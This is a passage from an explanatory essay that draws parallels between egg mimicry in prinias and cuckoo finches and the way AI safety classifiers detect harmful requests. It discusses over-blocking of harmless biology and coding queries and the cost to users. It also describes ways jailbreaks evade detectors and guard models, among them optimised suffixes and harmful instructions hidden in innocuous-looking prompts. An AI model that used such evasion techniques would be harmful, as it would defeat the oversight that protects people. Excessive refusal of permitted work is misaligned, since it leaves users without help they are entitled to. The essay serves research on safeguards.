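Prinias, the hosts of the cuckoo finch, show how a low threshold can lead to false alarms. Female cuckoo finches resemble female southern red bishops, which are common, harmless weaver birds. In *Evidence for aggressive mimicry in an adult brood parasitic bird*, Feeney, Troscianko and colleagues (2015) placed preserved birds 1.5 metres from the nests of 15 pairs of prinias in Zambia. Each pair saw a male and a female of both species, one at a time, for five minutes per bird.

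The prinias gave about as many alarm calls at the female bishop as at the female cuckoo finch and mobbed the two for about as long. They were much less aggressive towards the males of either species. The cuckoo finch's resemblance to the bishop did not protect her here, because the prinias attacked anything that looked like her.

Feeney and colleagues then tested whether seeing a possible parasite changed how prinias treated eggs. They showed each of 51 pairs one preserved bird and swapped one of the pair's eggs for another prinia's. About 58% of pairs rejected an egg after seeing a female cuckoo finch and 62.5% after seeing a female bishop, compared with 38.9% after seeing a male bishop. In terms of the theory, a parasite-like bird near the nest raises *p*, the chance that an egg is foreign, and so lowers the threshold for rejecting it. The prinias also tended to reject the eggs whose colour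 differed most from their own.

In two of the 16 trials with a female bishop, the prinias threw out one of their own eggs by mistake, which they did not do in trials with the other two birds. Two cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that a false alarm about a harmless bird can lose the prinias an egg.

The defence may still be worthwhile, because cuckoo finches try to parasitise at least 19% of nests at this site. A female removes at least one egg when she lays, and her chick usually outcompetes all of the host's young. For illustration, if one nest in five is parasitised and a miss does four times as much harm as a false alarm, β is 1. If only one nest in 50 is parasitised, β rises to about 12, and the prinias should tolerate eggs that look more foreign. Feeney and colleagues expect weaker defences where parasitism is rare, which would make the cuckoo finch's resemblance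 to bishops more useful there. They did not test this at other sites.

### How developers set the threshold

The formula requires developers to know how bad each kind of error is and what share of items are harmful, and they rarely know either precisely. A common alternative is to choose an acceptable false-alarm rate and reduce misses as far as possible. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, did this for filters at the AI company Anthropic that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For their main comparisons, they set the thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. They then measured how often human testers could get past each system.

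Such a low rate requires a very good classifier. In the worked example with *d*′ = 3, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% puts the threshold at 3.1, which lets 54% of harmful items through. Bringing misses back down to 6.7% at that threshold would require a *d*′ of 4.6.

Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial where its flags did not affect users, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. Part of the improvement came from passing suspicious conversations to a second classifier instead of refusing them immediately. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports the same 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries in a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

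Rates are much higher where harmful and harmless requests are harder to separate. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is unusually capable in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic tuned the model's safeguards conservatively and reported at launch that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05%, because it counts sessions instead of queries and includes correct blocks as well as false alarms.

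Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests a "safety margin" and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

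Anthropic went further for biology and launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that a miss could be catastrophic. It also describes reducing the harm from false alarms by having a less capable model answer the requests a classifier blocks, so the user usually still gets an answer. In the first worked example, cutting the harm from a false alarm to a tenth lowers the best threshold from 1.5 to 0.73. Misses fall from 6.7% to 1.2%, while false alarms rise to 23%.

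Users are still worse off when safeguards divert their questions to an older model that gives weaker answers. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in independent tests affected by its safeguards. On a different test, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% for tasks the safeguards diverted to the older model, though the diverted tasks may also have been harder.

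### Moving the threshold or improving the filter

Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks. An update in August 2026 cut diversions of biology queries by about 85%. Pogorelec reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that in early testing in November, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer for cybersecurity and 40% fewer for biology. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

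An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but only a better filter can reduce them without increasing misses. In the worked example, cutting false alarms by 85%, from 6.7% to 1%, would raise misses to 25% if *d*′ stayed at 3. Keeping misses at 6.7% would require a *d*′ of about 3.8. Anthropic attributes the August change to a classifier that better distinguishes harmless from risky biology after the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. The announcement gives no miss rates, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the change came from better separation. Some of the change may also have come from clearer rules about which requests count as harmful.

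When both error rates are available, anyone can separate how well a filter discriminates from where its threshold is set. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often language models refused to engage with biological sequences that were either toxins or harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% and 6.6%. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, *d*′ is about 1.3 for Sonnet and 2.2 for Opus, so Opus separates the sequences better and refuses fewer toxins only because its threshold is higher. If it refused as many harmless sequences as Sonnet does, it would refuse about 97% of the toxins. This calculation treats a refusal as a judgement that a sequence is dangerous, but *BioFirewall* cautions that a model may refuse as a matter of policy without having assessed the sequence.

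### What a false-alarm rate depends on

A filter's false-alarm rate also depends on the material it receives. The N(0,1) curve represents all harmless items as one group, but a question about treating a poisoning is closer to harmful material than a question about baking is. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) compared how often text guard models blocked harmful and harmless prompts. For one model, the gap was 87 percentage points with ordinary harmless prompts and only 22 with deliberately difficult ones, so its false-alarm rate was 65 points higher on the difficult prompts. For another, the gap shrank only from 80 points to 71. A filter with a false-alarm rate of 0.05% across all of a chatbot's traffic could therefore have a much higher rate among toxicologists or security engineers.

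How researchers count decisions can matter just as much. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) scored one run of a detector under two definitions of a detection. The detector caught 94.8% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 11.7% under one definition, and 0.8% with a false-alarm rate of 1.5% under the other. It also sent 68.5% of all traffic to a human reviewer, a workload that neither pair of figures reflects.

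*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can also make guard models block harmless requests. A false-alarm rate measured on ordinary traffic may therefore underestimate the rate when someone is trying to disrupt the service.

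## Whether a successful mimic can be detected

A receiver can miss fewer mimics without causing more false alarms only if the mimic differs from the original in some way. The receiver must also be able to perceive the difference and must act on it. A mimic gets through if any of these three conditions is not met, and the remedy depends on which one it is.

Biologists use two kinds of measure for mimicry. Trait-based measures compare features of the mimic and the original, such as their markings, while response-based measures compare how receivers treat the two. Few studies apply both to the same feature, although doing so can distinguish between explanations for imperfect mimicry. Only the traits should differ under relaxed selection, but receivers' responses should differ too if the original is evolving away from its mimic.

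### The scribbles on prinia eggs

*Combined measures of mimetic fidelity explain imperfect mimicry*, the study of the scribbles that all prinia eggs have and cuckoo finch eggs lack, made both kinds of measurement. Tanmay Dixit and colleagues measured the colour and markings of 215 prinia eggs and 123 cuckoo finch eggs from Zambia. Ordinary measures of marking size work badly for scribbles, which are long and thin, so the researchers added the ratio of squared perimeter to area, *P*²/*A*. This ratio is 4π, or about 12.6, for a round spot of any size, and 42²/20, or about 88, for a straight line 20 times as long as it is wide. They also counted the separate markings on each egg and subtracted the number of holes in the pattern. This figure is lower when scribbles join markings together.

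A statistical classifier using all the measurements assigned 91% of the prinia eggs and 86% of the cuckoo finch eggs to the right species. The two new measures contributed most to its decisions. The eggs therefore differ, and a person who looked for scribbles could probably sort them even better.

To find out whether prinias use this difference, the researchers swapped one egg in each of 44 nests for a real cuckoo finch egg and watched for four days. They chose eggs that closely matched the host's in colour, at least to human eyes. They had painted five scribbles on each of 17 eggs. To control for the paint, they had painted ten blotches covering about the same area on each of another 14, and to control for handling, they had painted scribbles in water on the remaining 13.

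If prinias recognised parasite eggs by their lack of scribbles, adding scribbles should have reduced rejection. But prinias rejected 65% of the scribbled eggs (11 eggs), compared with 57% of the blotched ones (8) and 62% of those painted with water (8). With so few eggs, the rough 95% interval for the difference between the scribbled eggs and both control groups combined is wide, from 24 percentage points less rejection to 35 points more. The experiment is good evidence against a very large reduction from scribbles, but a modest one could easily have gone undetected.

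The painted eggs were also incomplete copies. Five scribbles raised *P*²/*A* but did not significantly change the number of separate markings, perhaps because five were too few to connect many of them. A prinia that judges an egg by how connected its markings are might still have rejected the painted eggs.

Earlier simulations had estimated that prinias would reject 50% of parasite eggs laid at random, but the birds rejected more than that even when the colours matched. Dixit and colleagues infer that prinias use traits that researchers have not yet measured. A response-based measure can therefore reveal a difference that trait-based measures have missed, and the reverse can also happen.

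The experiment can't show whether prinias fail to see the scribbles or see them but ignore them. Birds typically have about a tenth of a human's sensitivity to contrast, so such thin lines may be invisible to prinias. Either way, cuckoo finches would have little to gain from evolving scribbles.

### How the viewing angle changes the evidence

The evidence available to a receiver may depend on its position. McEwen, Yeager and colleagues (2024), in *Detectability of a poison frog and its Batesian mimic*, studied two frogs from Ecuador. The poisonous *Ameerega bilinguis* and its harmless mimic *Allobates zaparo* both have red backs and yellow spots, and birds that have learned to avoid the poisonous frog also avoid the mimic. But the poisonous frog has a bright blue underside, while the mimic's is nearly black.

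The researchers showed people photographs of the frogs on fallen leaves and timed how long they took to click on each frog. The 108 people who searched views from above found the mimic faster than the original. Another 101 people searched views from ground level. They found the original faster when it faced them and showed its blue underside, but found the mimic faster from behind. They also found the mimic faster from the front when the frogs crouched and hid their undersides.

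This experiment tested only whether a frog could be found, not whether it could be told apart from its mimic. But in computer models of bird and snake vision, the undersides of the two also differed strongly in how they contrasted with the leaves. A snake facing the frogs therefore has a cue that a bird overhead lacks, so how much difference a predator can perceive depends on its viewpoint as well as its species.

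### Differences that a filter could use but does not

A filter's classifier receives only the embedding of the content, so it can't recover a difference that the embedding has lost. Even if the embedding has kept the difference, the classifier may give it no weight.

Researchers can tell these cases apart more easily in a filter than in a prinia. They can train a new classifier on the same embedding, using labelled examples of the mimic and its original. If the new classifier separates the two, the embedding contains the difference and the old classifier did not use it. Failure is harder to interpret, because the embedding may have lost the difference or may contain it in a form that this kind of classifier can't extract.

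Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Beyond AUROC*. One of their detectors, MTK, compares the activations produced by a prompt with those produced by 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmful. The researchers set its threshold to flag about 5% of harmless prompts from real users. With the language model Llama-3, the detector then caught only 0.2% of one family of jailbreaks, in which a machine-optimised string follows the harmful request. When they replaced 200 of the harmful reference prompts with examples of this type and reset the threshold, it caught all of them, so Llama-3's activations must already have contained a usable difference between these jailbreaks and harmless prompts.

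Showing a detector one mimic can make it worse at recognising others. After the change, average detection of the other eleven jailbreak families fell from 78.5% to 72.7% on Llama-3 and from 47.2% to 9.5% on Mistral. Detection of the targeted family also fell on Mistral.

### Why anomaly detection fails on ordinary-looking inputs

Adding reference prompts works only after someone has found examples of the mimic. Anomaly detection is meant to work without such examples. The detector learns what normal inputs look like and flags anything too different from them, whether or not it resembles a known kind of harm.

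One common measure of distance is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the words of a text hard to predict. Another is the Mahalanobis distance,

*D*(*e*) = √((*e* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*e* − μ))

where *e* is the input's embedding, μ is the average embedding of the normal examples and Σ describes how much they vary in each direction. Suppose that normal inputs have a standard deviation of 10 on one feature and 1 on another, and that the two features are uncorrelated. An input 10 units from the average on the first feature has a distance of 1, which is unremarkable. The same displacement on the second feature gives a distance of 10 and would almost certainly trigger an alert.

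An on-manifold input in a well-populated region lies close to the normal data, so a distance threshold low enough to flag it would also flag its harmless neighbours. More normal data would describe that region more precisely but wouldn't separate the input from those neighbours.

Some of these inputs are beyond any detector that uses the same embedding. At every threshold,

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV

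where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if harmful and harmless inputs have identical distributions in the embedding and 1 if they never overlap. If TV is 0.1, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% can catch at most 11% of the harmful inputs. An anomaly detector may do much worse than this limit, because it has no labels to indicate which differences matter. A fluent request for a weapon might be easy for a trained classifier to recognise and still be perfectly ordinary as text.

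The limit applies to one set of features, so a second detector can succeed if it uses others. A detector that measured only egg colour would accept a well-matched cuckoo finch egg, while one that measured *P*²/*A* would probably flag it. A second detector that also measured colour would mostly repeat the mistakes of the first.

### Earlier work on altered images

Researchers first encountered this problem with images altered to fool classifiers. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) confirmed that the usual altered images leave the manifold of real data, but found others that stay on it and still cause errors. Robustness to these on-manifold images was closely related to how well a classifier handled new data, so the errors they cause are in this sense ordinary mistakes found by deliberate search. Training on these images also improved the classifier's accuracy.

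Even off the manifold, detection is harder than it seems. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust to alterations of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to alterations of size ε/2. If the detector rejects an altered image, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of it for an image the detector accepts, then uses that image's label. The search always succeeds because the unaltered original is within range. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and within that distance the detector's accepted labels are correct by assumption.

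The search would take far too long in practice, but the proof is useful for checking published claims. If a detector is 90% robust to image changes of a given size, then a classifier must exist that is 90% robust to changes half that size. On one standard test of small images, the best known classifier was about 79% robust to changes of the smaller size. Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. Other researchers had already broken many of those detectors.

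The theorem works with any measure of distance, but it concerns alterations up to a fixed size. It is much less clear what that size should mean for a rewritten request.

### Recent measurements

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for anomaly detection. They argue that attacks must depart from normal language to exploit a model's weaknesses, so a filter should learn what is typical of safe use instead of listing harms. Their detector trains only on safe text, about 40,000 examples, and compares each new input with its nearest neighbours in three embeddings.

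The detector's false positive rate depended heavily on the kind of harm. With the threshold set to catch 95% of harmful items, one version wrongly flagged 2.0% of harmless prompts in a test on offensive language and 3.5% in a test on hate speech. The two versions flagged 78% and 88% of harmless prompts in the test on BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions, and 59% and 68% in the test on MaliciousInstruct, a set of harmful instructions.

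Seven of the nine older anomaly detectors in the comparison had an AUC below 0.4 on MaliciousInstruct. They usually rated the harmful prompts as more typical than the harmless ones, so reversing their scores would have given better results. In the offensive language test, the harmful items were social media posts, while the harmless ones came from collections of instructions for chatbots. The detector's good results on that test may be partly because it learned to distinguish posts from instructions, the same problem that leave-one-dataset-out testing exposed in probes.

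A combination of detectors may do better than anomaly detection alone. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained guard models on a dataset that excluded seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lying about using software tools. They then tested the models on those failures. To combine detectors, they added a multiple of the anomaly score to the guard model's score, using the largest multiple that did not reduce detection of familiar harms. They set all thresholds to allow false alarms on 1% of familiar harmless conversations.

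| Monitor | Unfamiliar failures caught, average | False alarms on harmless Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| One guard model | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Five guard models | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| Guard model and perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard model and Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard model and both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| Guard model and Mahalanobis distance, with 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

Using five guard models did not help, because their scores were highly correlated. Anomaly detectors did help. In one family of models, a small guard model with anomaly detection matched or beat one 20 times its size. With both anomaly detectors, detection of jailbreaks rose from 46.3% to 70.0%, but detection of insecure code rose only from 0% to 0.6%.

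Feng and colleagues looked for an explanation in the guard model's activations, which for familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Adding the Mahalanobis distance helped least with failures whose activations also lay near that line, as one would expect if the detector can't distinguish inputs whose activations fall where familiar ones do. Perplexity has a different weakness. A lie about a software tool may involve only a few surprising words, and averaging over the conversation hides them.

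The Swahili column shows that unusual material is often harmless. The false alarms occurred because the safe examples contained no Swahili, and adding 20 Swahili examples removed most of the false alarms without reducing detection. But a developer can correct only for harmless material that someone has noticed. Each correction also widens the range of inputs that the detector accepts, which might give a mimic more ways to avoid detection.

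The value of different features is clearest in the family of jailbreaks that end in a machine-optimised string. Tehabsim and colleagues tested detectors on four language models, with thresholds set for a 1% false-alarm rate. On three of the models, a perplexity detector caught every one of these prompts, while none of the four detectors that used the models' internal signals caught more than 0.2% of them. Across all twelve families, however, perplexity caught only 12 to 17% of jailbreaks on average, because many of them are fluent text.

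*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) compared perplexity with a new detector and found that neither was better on every type of jailbreak. On three handwritten types, perplexity had an AUC of 0.43 to 0.55, close to guessing, while the new detector scored above 0.99. On another type, perplexity scored 0.97 and the new detector 0.82. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) separates a model's representation of how a request is framed from that of its goal, then looks for anomalies in the framing alone. The framing might be unusual even when the request as a whole is not.

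These detectors still miss many jailbreaks when false alarms have to be rare. At a 1% false-alarm rate, none of the internal detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested caught more than 41.6% of jailbreaks on average. MTK had an average AUC of 0.962 on Llama-3 but caught only 17.4% at that false-alarm rate. Thresholds also transferred badly from one set of prompts to another. With its threshold set for 5% false alarms on a curated set of harmless prompts, MTK flagged 12 to 27% of harmless prompts from real users. All the jailbreaks were published ones that nobody had adapted to the detectors, so a determined sender would probably evade detection more often.

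### Theoretical limits on filtering

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some language models, no filter can catch every harmful prompt if it runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internals.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic problem that is quick to create but slow to solve. In the standard example, the task is to find the remainder when *r* raised to the power 2ᵗ is divided by *n*, where *n* is the product of two secret primes and, in real puzzles, is far too large to factor. Without the primes, the only known method is to square *r* repeatedly, *t* times in all, and extra computers don't help because each squaring depends on the result of the previous one. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. As a small example, suppose *n* is 77, *r* is 2 and *t* is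 10. Ten squarings, keeping only the remainder each time, give 16. Anyone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can divide 2¹⁰ by (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60, keep the remainder of 4 and calculate 2⁴ = 16 immediately.

In the proof, a sender encrypts a harmful instruction so that only the solution to such a puzzle unlocks it. The encrypted message looks like random numbers. A program that writes harmless prompts needs random numbers to choose among words, so the sender uses the message in their place. The resulting prompt reads like a harmless one. Ball and colleagues construct a language model that recovers the numbers from the words, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can barely do better than guessing.

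This is the most complete form of mimicry in the comparison. The harmful prompt does differ from a harmless one, since the model acts on the difference, but the filter can't compute that difference in time. The constructed model also behaves normally on almost all harmless prompts, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the problem.

The theorem depends on several premises, and each leaves something possible.

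| Premise | What the theorem does not rule out |
|---|---|
| The filter is much faster than the model | A filter with similar computing power |
| The filter cannot use the model's internals | Probes and other detectors that read activations |
| Harmless prompts vary enough to hide a message | Filtering for a service that accepts only a few fixed inputs |
| The model decodes and obeys hidden instructions | Filtering for a model that does not |
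| Secure time-lock puzzles exist | Any filter, if someone finds a fast way to solve them |

The first exception has limited use. Ball and colleagues point out that a filter as powerful as the model would itself need to be trustworthy, and a developer who had such a filter might as well use it in place of the model. The exception for probes is more practical, because they take little compute to run. But the theorem doesn't show that probes would succeed, and the recent measurements give no reason to expect them to catch everything.

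The premise about the model is the most open to dispute. No one has shown that an ordinary chatbot would decode such messages, and Ball and colleagues accept that the model they construct may be contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before, as in 2016, when a thief stole more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum through a flaw that had seemed theoretical. That is a good reason not to promise a perfect prompt filter. But it is little help in estimating how many harmful prompts a filter will miss in practice, because the theorem concerns the worst case and most senders have no such model to work with.

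A second theorem covers filters that check the model's answers. It holds even for filters with more computing power than the model, but it assumes harm that the filter cannot efficiently recognise, such as the distant consequences of a complicated business plan. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise in an answer, as with explicit instructions for building a bomb. Such a filter could block the answer to a disguised request even if no prompt filter could recognise the request.

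## How mimic and receiver change each other over time

Whether a receiver can detect a mimic also depends on how the two have changed each other. Brood parasites and their hosts show this most clearly. Hosts that throw out foreign eggs raise more of their own young, so rejection spreads. Once most hosts reject badly matched eggs, parasites that lay better copies leave more offspring, and the mimicry improves. Better mimicry in turn favours hosts that can still tell the eggs apart. According to *Experimental evidence that cuckoos choose host nests following an egg matching strategy*, eggs often become more varied within the host population as a result, so a given cuckoo egg matches some clutches but not others.

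Hosts can become better at noticing differences, or they can lay eggs that differ more from the parasite's. Biologists call the second response chase-away evolution, because the original evolves away from its mimic. Prinias can do both, since the same bird lays the original egg and inspects the foreign one. In Batesian mimicry, the original and the receiver are different species, so a wasp can change only its own appearance. It benefits from doing so if birds that have eaten many hoverflies start attacking wasps too.

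Theory predicts several possible outcomes. *Outcomes of Brood Parasite–Host Interactions Mediated by Egg Matching* describes models in which the parasite's eggs come to match the host's, models in which a difference persists, models that cycle without end and models in which several types of egg coexist. The outcome depends on what each model assumes about inheritance and about other pressures on the eggs' appearance. Biologists need measurements of both species over many generations to find out which outcome occurs in nature, and these are rare.

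### Fifty years of prinia and cuckoo finch eggs

The best record so far comes from southern Zambia. For *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system*, Dixit, Lund and colleagues (2023) analysed photographs of 414 prinia eggs and 162 cuckoo finch eggs laid between 1970 and 2020. The older eggs, mostly from the 1980s, came from a private collection.

Dixit and colleagues focused on the complexity of the eggs' patterns. Prinia eggs have more complex patterns than cuckoo finch eggs, and prinias are more likely to reject an egg whose complexity differs from that of their own. Cuckoo finches should therefore evolve more complex patterns to match prinia eggs, and prinias should evolve more complex patterns to keep their eggs distinguishable. The complexity score combined six measurements, including the number of markings and how much they varied in size, position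 and orientation, with weights chosen to best predict which foreign eggs prinias reject. The researchers put the score on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling counts the same at any level, because prinias respond to relative differences.

Prinia eggs were an estimated 58% more complex. Across the two species, complexity rose by about 0.5% a year (95% interval 0.05% to 0.9%), or about 28% over 50 years. To see whether the resemblance had improved, the researchers divided the eggs into an early and a late group and compared every cuckoo finch egg with every prinia egg in the same group. They also trained a statistical classifier to identify the species from complexity alone.

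| | Laid 1970–2002 | Laid 2012–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Prinia eggs | 82 | 332 |
| Cuckoo finch eggs | 34 | 128 |
| Average difference in log complexity between a prinia and a cuckoo finch egg (95% interval) | 0.46 (0.38–0.55) | 0.42 (0.39–0.45) |
| Eggs the classifier assigned to the right species (95% interval) | 72% (63–80%) | 70% (61–78%) |

Neither measure improved significantly. The cuckoo finches had evolved towards their hosts and were still about as easy to tell apart from them.

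A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Let *g* be the gap in log complexity between host and parasite. If the host moves ahead by *v* each year and the parasite closes a fraction *k* of the gap, next year's gap is

*g*′ = (1 − *k*)*g* + *v*

and it stops changing when *g* = *v*/*k*. Suppose that *v* is 0.005, or 0.5% a year, and that the parasite closes 1% of the gap each year. The gap then settles at 0.5, which makes the host's eggs about 65% more complex, however close the mimicry was to begin with. If the hosts stopped changing, the parasite would halve the gap in about 70 years. Imperfect mimicry can therefore persist even when the mimic is evolving quickly.

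The evidence for change is weaker in the hosts than in the parasites. Dixit and colleagues found no significant difference between the two rates, but their best estimate is that complexity rose 0.4 percentage points a year more slowly in prinias than in cuckoo finches, with an interval from 0.9 points slower to 0.1 points faster. The two species may have changed at the same rate, or the prinias may have changed very little. The early sample is also small, and the intervals are consistent with an improvement in mimicry of up to about 12%.

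Dixit and colleagues caution that the study is correlational, so something else could have changed both species in the same direction. They consider predators and climate, and find both unlikely causes. Predators might favour certain patterns, but the main predators at the site are snakes, which hunt mostly by smell and infrared, and prinia nests are enclosed. Markings absorb heat, so a warming climate should favour eggs with fewer of them, which would have made the patterns simpler. Fading of the old eggs is also an unlikely explanation, since a paler background would have made faint markings easier to detect and raised the early eggs' scores.

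### A genetic limit on the parasite

The cuckoo finch may also be unable to produce some of the eggs it needs. *Genetic architecture facilitates then constrains adaptation in a host-parasite coevolutionary arms race* (Spottiswoode, Tong and colleagues, 2022) found that females inherit the appearance of their eggs only from their mothers. The genes are almost certainly on the W chromosome, which only female birds carry.

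This maternal inheritance lets one parasite species mimic the eggs of several hosts. Cuckoo finches at the Zambian site use four species of warbler whose eggs look different, and finches raised by different hosts mate with each other. If egg colour came from both parents, a daughter could inherit genes for the wrong host from her father. Spottiswoode and colleagues sequenced mitochondrial DNA, which also passes only from mothers, in 145 cuckoo finches. Each maternal line matched a single host species. Among the finches that parasitise prinias, one maternal line laid blue to white eggs and another laid red to white ones. The rest of the genome was not divided by host, which confirmed that the lines interbreed.

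The drawback of maternal inheritance is that two cuckoo finch lines cannot combine their traits. Some prinias lay olive-green eggs, which require both the blue and red pigments. Prinias seem to inherit egg colour from both parents, so they can combine the two. The geneticist Reginald Punnett, who proposed the maternal inheritance hypothesis in 1933, showed that crosses between chickens from blue-egg and red-egg breeds could produce birds with olive-green eggs. A cuckoo finch has either the blue line's W chromosome or the red line's. Olive-green eggs have recently become more common among the prinias in the area, as one would expect if they are safer, and no known cuckoo finch copies them.

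Spottiswoode and colleagues describe the constraint as likely rather than proven because nobody has identified the genes. The parasite may also have had less time to evolve patterns. *Visual complexity of egg patterns predicts egg rejection according to Weber's law* points out that the cuckoo finch's closest relatives lay plain white eggs, whereas the prinia's lay patterned ones, so the cuckoo finch probably evolved patterns more recently. Over the 50-year record, the parasite's patterns became more complex without any mixing between lines, which suggests that the constraint is not absolute.

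If the hosts pull ahead, the parasite could survive by switching to a host species that has not evolved defences, or by relying more on young prinias that have not yet learned what their own eggs look like.

### Biases that come and go

Mimetic eggs have to resemble an original, but the same kind of cycle can occur when senders exploit a receiver's hidden preferences. In the simplest models of hidden preferences, the receiver stays the same while senders discover its biases. In *The evolution of exploitation and honesty in animal communication* (1995), David Krakauer and Rufus Johnstone simulated the evolution of both sides, using artificial neural networks as receivers. Senders repeatedly found signals that got a stronger response than was warranted. Each exploitable bias was short-lived because receivers with it did worse, so selection removed it. But new biases kept arising, and the receivers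 never became immune to exploitation.

Signals stayed partly honest when producing them burdened the sender, because exaggerating added to the burden. If signals were never honest, receivers would gain nothing by responding to them, and senders would have no response to exploit.

Dawkins and Guilford (1995) objected to simple networks in *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?*, and their objection applies here too. It matters less here than for claims about particular ornaments, because the simulation is about how biases come and go, not which ones an animal has. The reward models that Wolf and colleagues retrained behaved similarly, in that retraining reduced over-optimisation but did not end it.

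### Spam filtering as a game

Email spam filters went through the same cycle. Early filters worked well until spammers learned which words made a message look legitimate. As spammers kept changing their messages, developers had to keep repairing the filters by hand. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) proposed treating this as a game between a classifier and an adversary, so that the classifier could adjust to the adversary's next change in advance.

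In the experiments, the spammer gained 20 points for every spam message that got through. In the simplest version, the spammer could only add words, losing 1 point for each, so a disguise could use up to 20 words. The filter gained 1 point for a correct decision and lost 1 point for a miss. It lost 10, 100 or 1,000 points for a false alarm, depending on the experiment, because losing a legitimate email is much worse than receiving an unwanted one.

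The spammer moves first, choosing the cheapest change that gets a message past an ordinary filter and making it only if the gain exceeds the cost. The new filter accounts for this strategy. For each incoming message, it adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that a spammer would have turned into exactly this one, then compares the total with the probability that a legitimate sender wrote the message.

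Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. With a false-alarm penalty of 10, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the spammer adapted and all 481 afterwards. The new filter missed 93. It blocked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary filter blocked two. A spammer would have disguised almost any message that looked like spam, so one that still looked like spam was more likely to be legitimate.

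The spammer's disguises were harder to anticipate when they could replace words with synonyms instead of adding new ones, but the new filter still missed far fewer messages than the ordinary one, 164 compared with 408.

These results depend on favourable assumptions. Each player knew the other's payoffs, and the spammer knew the ordinary filter in full but did not expect it to change. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek call perfect knowledge unrealistic, but they show that an attacker can learn enough about a simple filter to evade it. The filter would also do worse if it predicted the spammer's strategy wrongly.

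Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and the filter take turns for several rounds. The filter's score kept alternating between two values. Words that looked legitimate in one round appeared in so much spam that the next filter no longer treated them as signs of legitimate mail. Spammers then dropped those words, which made them look legitimate again. This is a small example of the endless cycles that some models predict for cuckoos and their hosts. A filter trained only on the latest attacks can lose its defence against older ones.

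### When honest senders adapt too

In the spam game, legitimate senders never change their messages. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) studied situations where everyone adapts, such as school admissions. They cite the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school selected pupils by the number of books at home, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

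In this game the classifier moves first and publishes its rule. Each applicant can then change their features, but doing so subtracts from their payoff. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so an applicant will make the changes needed to be accepted if they subtract less than 2.

Suppose that pupils from homes with more than 100 books really do succeed, and that each extra book costs 0.02. A family will then buy up to 99 books to get a child accepted. The payoffs for three families under two possible rules are:

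| Books at home | School requires 100 books | School requires 200 books |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Buys 70: 1 − 1.4 = −0.4 | Buys none, rejected: −1 |
| 120 | Buys none, accepted: 1 | Buys 80: 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 |
| 220 | Buys none, accepted: 1 | Buys none, accepted: 1 |

If the school requires 100 books, it accepts all three children, one of them wrongly. Raising the requirement to 200 eliminates mistakes, because only families that already have more than 100 books find it worthwhile to reach 200. But the family with 120 books now has to pay to show that its child deserves a place, which was already true. This is the closest these games come to chase-away evolution, since a deserving applicant has to move further from the undeserving ones.

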